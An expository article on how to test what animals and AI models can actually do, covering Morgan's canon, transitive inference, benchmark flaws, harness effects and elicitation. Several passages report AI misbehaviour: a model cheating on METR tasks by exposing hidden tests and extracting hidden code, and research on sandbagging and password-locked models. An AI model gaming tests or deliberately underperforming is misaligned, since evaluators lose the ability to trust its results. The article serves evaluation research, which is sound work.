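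A second objection is that a simpler mechanism is not necessarily more likely. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that simplicity counts in favour of a theory only given background assumptions that fit the particular case. It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. In a 1967 study that Rane and colleagues describe, chimpanzees picked the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which situation, rather than a single general rule to pick the match. Someone who judged simplicity by the number of rules would have preferred the wrong explanation.

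On one reading of Morgan's work, which the encyclopedia attributes to Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich, he based the canon on the idea that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and must therefore be rarer. He did not base it on simplicity. The rarity of higher faculties is a sensible reason to start out sceptical, but evidence can outweigh it. In a hypothetical group of 400 animals, 300 have only a lower mechanism and 100 have a higher one. If the lower mechanism produces some behaviour in 10% of the first group, and the higher one produces it in 90% of the second, then 30 animals from the first group and 90 from the second will show it. An animal that shows the behaviour is therefore three times as likely to have the higher mechanism as to have only the lower one, even though the higher mechanism is rarer.

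The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich points out another problem with arguing from rarity. If researchers attribute every ambiguous result to associative learning, it will seem more common than it is, and they may then cite its apparent frequency as a reason to keep favouring that explanation.

The best defence of the canon is that people are known to see minds where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometric shapes, and almost everyone described it in human terms, such as the shapes chasing or fighting each other. If researchers have the same tendency, a rule that pushes them the other way could make their judgements more accurate on average. The philosopher Mike Dacey accepts that the bias exists but doubts that a general rule is the best remedy. He suggests reducing the bias directly, for example by asking researchers to imagine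 an unlikely animal, like an insect, behaving intelligently. People can also be biased against animals, because they overrate human thinking and hold animals to a standard that humans don't meet.

Morgan's canon is more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding what to believe. If nobody has tested a plausible lower explanation, neither the higher ability nor the lower one has been established. A sceptic who invoked the canon would have been right to doubt that Clever Hans could do arithmetic, but would still not have known how the horse got his answers.

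### Finding a test that separates the explanations

Researchers can begin by listing the ways a subject could succeed without the ability. They then need a situation in which a subject with the ability would behave differently from one relying on these alternatives.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example from research on infants. In a 2007 study, infants watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the infants later reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. But a second team noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill, which happened only in the scenes with the helper, so the infants may just have liked the bouncing.

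The second team made the circle bounce in the helping scene, in the hindering scene, or in both. The infants preferred the puppet from the scene with the bounce, and when the circle bounced in both scenes, they chose each puppet about half the time. The original study's first author replied that the new puppet shows might have made it harder to see what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The original team had run controls, including one for a preference for upward movement, but had not thought of the bounce.

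Testing on new material matters because a subject may have memorised the answers. In one study that Rane and colleagues cite, pigeons learned to match pictures. Those trained with 24 pictures memorised what to do, while those trained with up to 768 learned a general rule. Their scores on familiar pictures would not have revealed this difference.

Testing with new material rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut would fail on that material. A monkey that can tell three spots from five may be counting, or it may be comparing the amount of black on each card. An experimenter can keep the total black area the same, but then the spots on the card with five will be smaller, and the monkey can go by their size. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace tested macaques with seven sets of pictures, each designed to remove a different way of succeeding without using number.

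Errors can help to identify the method, as they did with Hans, but correct answers are worth examining too. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models of that period puzzles that showed how some coloured grids changed into others. The solver had to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and state it in words. When the models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the models' other correct answers, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the concept that the puzzle was meant to test. A model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer, so the remaining 30% is only a rough estimate of how often it solved a puzzle in an unintended way. Checking only the grids would not have revealed these cases.

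### Transitive inference in pigeons and language models

If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *transitive inference*. According to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*, researchers have tested many animals for it, from primates to insects, and most have passed.

Experimenters can't tell a pigeon that A is taller than B, so they use rewards to teach it an order. Allen (2006) calls a task with five items the main way of studying transitive inference in the laboratory. The pigeon sees two pictures at a time and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. It then sees B and D together for the first time. The experimenter avoids testing A or E because choosing A has always brought food and choosing E never has. B and D were each the right choice in one pair and the wrong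 one in another, so a pigeon that chooses B seems to have worked out the order.

But the pigeon could also choose B because of its reward history. In an invented example, the pigeon sees each pair 100 times. It soon learns to choose A, which always brings food, so it wrongly picks B over A only 5 times. It wrongly picks C over B 15 times, D over C 25 times and E over D 10 times. In total, it chooses B 90 times and gets food 85 times (94%), and it chooses D 115 times and gets food 90 times (78%). A pigeon that goes for the picture that has brought food more reliably will choose B over D, without any idea that the pictures form an order.

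An experimenter can separate these explanations by giving the pigeon another 1,000 trials with D and E. If it chooses D every time, it will have been rewarded on 98% of the trials in which it chose D, a higher rate than for B. A pigeon that relies on reward history should now prefer D, while one that has learned the order should still prefer B.

Different pigeons may pass the same test in different ways. Olga Lazareva's laboratory at Drake University found that damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, impaired performance only in pigeons that were not relying on reward values. The group's average score would not have shown that the birds were using different methods.

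Errors are less helpful here than they were with Hans. People, monkeys and pigeons find it easier to compare items that are far apart in the order. We would expect this if they imagine the items along a line, but reward history can produce a similar pattern. In the invented example, choosing C has been rewarded 83% of the time, so C's record is closer to B's than D's is, and a pigeon comparing records would find B and C harder to tell apart than B and D.

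It is therefore unclear how many of the animals that pass are reasoning. Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans*, warns against concluding too quickly that the ability is found throughout the animal kingdom. Allen notes that explanations based on association have a problem too, because they were refined to fit the five-item task. Nobody knows how well they would work for a monkey that must track dozens of others in a social hierarchy.

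Rane and colleagues applied the same kinds of control to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They gave it six statements that ranked seven animals by size, each comparing one animal with the next, and then asked it to compare pairs. It was right 97% of the time. But it could have been relying on what it had learned about animals in training, so they also gave it statements that reversed the animals' true order. Its accuracy fell to 78%, which suggests that its training was interfering. When they replaced the animals with random strings of characters, for which it had learned no order in training, it scored 92%.

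Rane and colleagues then tried a version closer to the pigeon experiments. GPT-4o chose between two words at a time and was told only whether its choice was correct. It mastered the training pairs within a few trials, but when it had to choose between words it had not seen together, it was right only 40% of the time, about what it would get by guessing. They conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences.

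This is a fair conclusion if a general ability has to work in every format. But the score with random strings is good evidence that the model could make the inference when the order was stated in words. In the second experiment, the feedback did not indicate that the words formed an order, so the model may have learned each pair as a separate fact. Reward history would not have helped it much either. In the pigeon example, the useful differences came from the bird's mistakes. When a model makes very few mistakes, almost every word it chooses is correct, so the words' reward histories differ little. Rane and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, so their results do not show whether newer models have the same limits.

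### A benchmark with errors in both directions

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each bug and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. Its score depends on hidden tests. According to OpenAI, some fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that the fix has not broken anything else.

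In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it. According to Moen (2026), the audit found evidence that leading models from several companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had been exposed to benchmark solutions in training. This exposure inflates scores because a model trained on a solution can reproduce it without being able to fix an unfamiliar bug.

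The audit also found faulty tests that lower scores. OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. According to OpenAI, some tests were too specific, and some problem descriptions allowed several reasonable interpretations when the tests accepted only one.

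The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model had trouble with, and faulty tests are one reason for such trouble. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The true number could be higher, since the audit did not cover 362 of the problems.

The two kinds of error do not cancel out. They may affect different problems and different models, and nobody knows how large either effect is for a given score. They can also combine when a test accepts only one particular fix and the description doesn't say which. A model that has seen the answer will then pass more easily than one that writes a good fix of its own, so a success may reflect exposure to the answer rather than skill.

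This happened even though OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original benchmark had the same kinds of fault, and three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. People found the remaining faults when they looked closely at the problems that a strong model kept failing. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

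### One model and three time horizons

Sometimes testers know that a model has taken a shortcut but still have to decide how to score the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*. It gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each takes a skilled person. Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which METR estimates that a model would succeed half the time. A horizon of 11 hours refers to the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model works, and the model may still fail some shorter tasks.

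METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task the model submitted code designed to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

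| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours in the second row is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate rules out very little.

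Each way of handling cheating has a different weakness. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills when it may only have found a flaw in the test. Counting it as failure is better for measuring how often the model completes a task within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

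METR also considered benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, and judged from them that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Testers would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to find out what the model would have done without the shortcuts, because more statistical work on the same attempts can't show that. Pfungst did something similar when he fitted larger blinders after Hans had looked round the small ones. Testers would also have to take the instructions into account when comparing results, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

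## Finding what prompts, time limits and tools conceal in an AI model

People who test AI models can give a model the same problems again with one condition changed, and it will remember nothing of its last attempt. Hare and colleagues could not do this with their chimpanzees. Repeating the test in this way makes it fairly easy to find out whether a low score comes from the model or from the test. Changing the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, can change the score a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

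### Auditing a low score

To audit a model, the tester lists the limits that the test placed on it, then relaxes them one at a time and records how much the score changes. Each adjustment should remove an obstacle without doing the task for the model.

| Limit | A change that relaxes it | A change that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rephrase the instructions or show a few solved examples | Hint at the answer |
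| Answer format | Accept any clear statement of the answer | Offer choices that give the answer away |
| How text is split into tokens | Put commas in long numbers or spaces between letters | Do part of the sum |
| Room for reasoning | Let the model write out its steps | Supply the steps |
| Token budget | Raise it until the score levels off | Allow endless attempts and pick out the correct one |
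| Tools | Provide a calculator or let the model run code | Provide a calculator in a test of arithmetic |
| Harness | Keep the model's earlier reasoning available | Build in a strategy for that particular test |

The tester should put each limit back before relaxing the next. If the prompt's wording and the token budget change together and the score rises by 20 points, nobody can tell which change was responsible. After these separate tests, it is worth relaxing several limits at once, because one limit can hide the effect of relaxing another. For example, a model that has to answer in a single word gets no benefit from a larger token budget until it is also allowed to write out its reasoning.

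A small rise in score may be luck. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 problems right, and 46 after a change of wording. If it gained six problems and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided only once in 64 times. If it gained 20 and lost 14, chance would produce a rise at least that big about one time in five. The score is 46 in both cases, so a tester needs to compare the results problem by problem. A tester who tries thirty prompts and keeps the best one also needs to test it again on new problems, as with an animal test that has been redesigned repeatedly.

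The way a language model splits text can hide its skill at arithmetic. Models read and write in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or short groups of digits. Voudouris and colleagues note that a model may treat common numbers such as 100 and 99 as single tokens, which causes trouble with a sum like 100100100 + 999999. Some models split long numbers into groups of three from the left. They read 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 as 890 and 12, so digits from the same column end up in groups that don't match. Writing the numbers as 1,234,567 and 89,012 makes the groups line up by column. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), Singh and Strouse found that inserting commas made OpenAI's models of the time much better at addition. Commas don't supply any skill at arithmetic, so the models had been better at it than their original scores suggested.

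### Three ways a competent model can fail

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a language model fail at something it is able to do. The most familiar are auxiliary task demands, such as having to judge a sentence explicitly in a test of grammar. These demands can also make comparisons with people unfair. In one study, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

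*Test-time computational bottlenecks* are limits on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few passes, the model favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The wording and answer format stayed the same, so the change came from the extra computation.

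*Mechanistic interference* occurs when a network has learned a good method but another process inside it disrupts that method. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Partway through training, the network had developed a general method for these sums but still did badly on ones it had not seen, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. It improved when further training removed the memorised answers. The audit above would probably have missed this interference, because the obstacle was not in the prompt, the budget or the tools. The researchers found it by examining the network's internals.

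An audit that finds no hidden ability is weaker evidence than one that finds some. If the score rises when a tester relaxes a limit, that limit was holding the model back. If nothing on the list changes the score, the model may lack the ability, or the obstacle may be something the tester didn't think of or couldn't change.

### When small models suffer most

Developmental psychologists have long suspected that the extra demands of a test hurt younger children's performance more than older children's. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. They tested four abilities, each in a more demanding and a less demanding way.

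For two of the abilities, the demanding version required the model to produce an answer, while the easier version compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer in a fixed set. One was analogical reasoning, tested by having the model complete patterns of digits. The other was reflective reasoning, which involves resisting an answer that comes to mind too readily. For example, if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, not the tempting $3.

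The other two abilities were predicting the last word of a passage and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the demanding version, the model had to answer a question about the text. The easier version measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the word or the sentences.

Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap between versions tended to shrink as the models got larger. The link between size and the gap was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, though only narrowly for grammar, and was not significant for reflective reasoning. For tests with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds instead of percentage points, which is sensible because a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%.

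They also tested the model OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training. On both tasks, the easier version revealed the ability earlier. Someone who used only the demanding version would have concluded that the model learned the skill later than it did.

In the Pythia family of models, however, the gap stayed about the same at most sizes. Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored close to chance when asked which sentence was more grammatical, so Hu and Frank suspect that the gap might start to shrink only in larger versions. Another group had found models better at producing answers than at choosing them from a list, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to mislead.

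Hu and Frank could not test models that companies offer only through an online service, because their method needs the probabilities of individual tokens. Today's much larger models may well understand a question about grammar easily, but more recent results suggest that strong models still have large gaps between ability and performance, though the demands that cause them have changed. A small model may fail because of a question's format, while a strong one may fail because it loses its earlier reasoning halfway through a long game.

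### Answering at once

Most language models do a fixed amount of computation for each token they write. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that Transformers, the usual design for these models, cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if they have to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more rounds of computation, and each round can use what the model has already written. *Reasoning models* are trained to make good use of this extra computation. In a 2025 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, allowing more tokens for reasoning raised scores on difficult mathematics and science problems. GPT-5.4 improved in the same way on Jiang and Zhai's puzzles about people in a line.

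A model that has to answer immediately resembles Hardwick's participants, who pressed the old key when they had too little time to override a habit. Both may give wrong answers that they would not give with more time.

Extra time means something different for a language model than for a person. A person can keep thinking during ten seconds of silence, but an ordinary language model does more work only when it produces more tokens. A person under pressure may also be anxious, and may have a fast pathway that acts before slower control is ready. A model's immediate answer comes from the same network that would have written the longer reasoning, so we need not assume that a separate, faster system produced it.

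Written reasoning gives a model extra time and, like pen and paper, a record of earlier steps to look back at. An experimenter can give a person extra time without paper, but a larger token budget gives an ordinary language model both at once. The model that Geiping and colleagues built improved with more internal passes even though it wrote nothing down, so at least some of the benefit of extra computation does not depend on notes.

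### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which reported that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. The debate that followed was mostly about which limits of the test could explain the failures.

The Apple team used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two sets of counters have to swap sides. In River Crossing, several pairs of people cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

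On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on larger ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. When the researchers included the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Many readers took these results as proof that the models could not really reason.

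The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen later called it a joke that had gone viral and acknowledged its mistakes. But some of its main objections were right, so they deserve separate answers.

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" correctly pointed out that the Apple team's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, because the boat holds only three people. Scoring them as failures was an error in the test, but it does not explain all the poor results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, even though it was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needed 31.

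The objection about output length was only partly right. A tower of *n* discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. If each move takes ten tokens, fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. No model could have passed that test, however good it was at solving the puzzle. But ten discs need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models' accuracy had already collapsed at that size, so the token limit can't fully explain the failures.

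The reply also reported that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for 15 discs. This answers the claim that they don't know how to solve it, because it shows that they knew the procedure, which is in many programming textbooks. But it doesn't show that they could carry out the procedure for hundreds of moves without a mistake, and the Apple team had found that they failed even when given the procedure.

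A sudden collapse on larger puzzles could come from a small, constant error rate rather than from a model ceasing to reason at a certain size. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the solution, it will solve a tower of five discs, which takes 31 moves, about 73% of the time. It will succeed about 8% of the time with eight discs, which take 255 moves, and almost never with ten. But a constant error rate would not explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became harder, so it is probably not the full explanation either.

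Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long, but the models still began to struggle at around eight discs. The limit on output had therefore hidden some ability, but not enough to support the original claims for the models. On River Crossing, however, models solved some puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only puzzles that had solutions.

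That success is less impressive than it sounds, because any solvable puzzle of that size needs a boat for at least four people. With such a boat, one pair can simply take the others across one pair at a time, returning together for the next. A puzzle with 100 pairs and a big boat can therefore be easier than one with three pairs and a small boat. The number of moves is a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle requires, which weakens both the original comparison between puzzles and any boast about solving the larger ones.

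In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completing a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system gave each move, along with a strategy, to a fresh copy of a language model and used voting among several answers to catch errors. This shows that a model can make each move reliably enough for such a system to work. But the researchers supplied the plan, the bookkeeping and the checking, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could have managed those parts itself.

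The models in the Apple study are now several generations old, so this evidence doesn't establish what current models can do. The part of the original finding that still holds is narrower than the study's title. Those models often failed to carry out long procedures even when they knew the method and had enough room to write the answer.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark, found that people could solve all the games. Players also score higher if they finish a game in fewer actions.

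ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

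| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of effort, but the gap is large at every level. The table also shows how one limit can hide another. With the Standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points to the score. With the Provider Adapter, it made almost no difference, partly because the scores were already close to 100%. A tester who used only the Standard harness might have concluded that Astra needed more reasoning to play these games well, when keeping track of its earlier work mattered far more.

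With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Part of this difference may be chance, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The Standard run with no reasoning also cost more than the one with maximum effort, at almost $50,000 compared with about $26,000. The effort setting is therefore not a simple measure of the total token budget, and the column doesn't show what Astra would score with twice as many tokens and nothing else changed.

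The Provider Adapter scored higher without using more tokens or time. In runs where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. However, it both preserved hidden reasoning and used compaction, and ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. In the bottom row of the table, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the model's effort set to "none". If a model at that setting writes little or no hidden reasoning, the harness has little to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from compaction, or simply from having more of the earlier conversation available. Running each feature alone would show how much it contributes.

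A language model can't play a game on its own, because something has to pass it the state of the board and carry out its moves. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent based on a language model as the model plus its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This is partly right, but 62.7% is also the score of a model with a harness. It makes more sense to ask what each harness contributes, and whether that contribution is part of the ability we want to measure.

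The Provider Adapter gives Astra memory but no information about the rules of the games or how to find them. People who played the games could remember what they had just been thinking, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to their situation than a harness that keeps only written notes. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence that Astra has the competence to solve games like these, and much of the shortfall under the Standard harness reflects an auxiliary demand.

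ARC Prize has a reasonable argument for keeping the Standard harness. The harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and leaves it to choose what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to handle. Anyone who counts good note-taking as part of the ability should take the 62.7% seriously. The Standard harness also allows a fair comparison between companies, since each company's own features may help its models by different amounts.

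Other harnesses contribute much more than memory. The Decoder reported that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% mostly reflects what the builders knew about that game. Trying the same harness on a new game is a simple way to check this. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, and scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 without it. To interpret that result, we would need to know how much of the strategy the harness supplied.

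François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, takes roughly the same position. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. But the people in the human tests had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

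Chollet was responding to a dispute about GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% after it retained Sol's reasoning and switched on compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. The title says that the scores tripled, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games.

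At maximum effort, the better harness added about 31 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. If these results are roughly comparable, the gap did not shrink as OpenAI's models improved. This is a reason not to assume that stronger models need less careful testing, though it doesn't contradict Hu and Frank, who studied much smaller models and different demands.

Many reports of Astra's release, including one by The Next Web, compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web later pointed out that the figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, and it is the better measure of how much the new model improved. The 99.9% is more useful for judging what Astra might do in practice, because any developer who uses OpenAI's service can switch on the features used to get that score.

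## When an AI model can do a task but does not

A better harness or a larger token budget helps much less when a model is not attempting the intended task than when it is. The model may not approach the task as the tester intended, or its developers may have trained it to refuse. It may also underperform deliberately, which violates the usual assumption that a test subject is trying to do well.

When an animal is too full or too frightened to do a task, researchers can wait until it is hungry again or has settled. Waiting does not change how a model responds, because that comes from its training. To get the model to do the task, the tester has to change the instructions or train it further.

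### Misread tasks and refusals

A single instruction is sometimes enough to make a model do something it does not do by default. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined how well models hold back unsolicited advice. Phrases typical of such advice, like "have you tried", appeared in about 35% of the turns of OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 18% for the older GPT-4.1. Adding one instruction brought GPT-5's restraint back to the level of the earlier generation. The paper concludes that GPT-5 had the ability all along and that its default behaviour suppressed it. That conclusion is fair if the ability is holding back on request, but the result does not show that GPT-5 can notice when advice is unwelcome, because the instruction removed the need to notice.

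Refusals can look like incompetence too. On *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about crime, the small model Gemma-2B got low scores for harmfulness. It refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the requests, but when it did answer, it could be as specific as larger models. This is good evidence that refusals, rather than an inability to give detailed answers, caused most of the low scores. It is weaker evidence of what the model could have done with the requests it refused, which may have been harder than the ones it answered.

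A single score can't separate refusals from failed attempts. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts refusals as failures by default, even in two task categories where refusing is the safe and correct response. It therefore also reports scores that count those refusals as passes. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts replies to harmless requests into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

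Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 50. Its score is 40%, but it solved 80% of the problems it attempted. If it had attempted all 100, it could have scored anywhere from 40% to 90%. A tester can narrow this range by giving the model harmless problems that need the same skill, or by fine-tuning it until it attempts the problems it refused.

### Fine-tuning as a test

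In fine-tuning, the tester trains an existing model on a limited set of problems paired with good answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more probable. The examples show the model what the tester wants if it misread the task, and give it practice in answering if it refused. If training on a handful of examples greatly improves the model's performance on new problems, it could probably do the task before training.

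Methods for drawing out hidden abilities are hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how much hidden ability it has. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, avoided this problem by training models to hide abilities unless given a password. The researchers therefore knew what each model could do, and could test whether other techniques revealed the hidden abilities without the password.

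They used the standard password lock and a tougher lock of their own, based on circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts the internal activity behind an unwanted output. They tried to break both locks with prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, in which the experimenter alters a model's internal activity while it is running.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the models' actual ability with both kinds of lock, and steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the ability behind the tougher lock, so someone who had tried only the multiple-choice questions might have decided that good prompts were enough. The results also suggested that combining techniques helps. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

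If steering fails to elicit an ability from a model that answers well with the password, the problem is the steering, because the model is known to have the ability. An ordinary model that didn't respond to steering might simply lack the ability. The password serves as a positive control, like the food that magpies readily took from beside the shiny objects.

It is less clear how far the ranking applies to abilities that nobody hid on purpose. A lock may be easier to undo than a natural obstacle, because the locked model can already do the whole task and only a recent addition prevents it, whereas an ordinary model may have the parts of a skill without ever having combined them. But a lock may also be harder to undo, because the researchers designed the tougher one to withstand elicitation. Natural obstacles, such as a model misreading a question that could be worded more clearly, were not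 designed to do so.

A more recent result complicates the advice to fine-tune. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared full fine-tuning, which can adjust all of a model's parameters, with a method that targets its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The researchers gave each method four, eight or sixteen examples and ran five trials with each number. The targeted method recovered more of the suppressed ability in nearly every comparison, and its results always varied less. On Mistral-24B, it recovered more with four examples than full fine-tuning did with sixteen.

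The targeted method also learns from examples, so the result is not evidence against using training as a test. It does show that adjusting all of a model's weights at once is not always the best way to train. A tester who runs full fine-tuning once on four examples and sees little change may just have been unlucky.

### Did the training draw out the ability or teach it?

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had the ability beforehand. Archerfish that aimed correctly under a new rule after hundreds of turns had clearly learned it during the experiment. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with training. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power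 may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is already there, while teaching a model a new one takes more of both.

In an invented example, two models each score 4% on a test of reading Roman numerals. Model A saw many Roman numerals in training, but when given "MCMXCIV" it writes a few lines about old buildings instead of the number. Model B had the same training, except that its developers first removed every text containing Roman numerals. A tester fine-tunes both models on the same hundred examples and tests them on other numerals before the fine-tuning, after five examples, and after all hundred.

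| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 81% | 6% |
| 100 | 93% | 38% |
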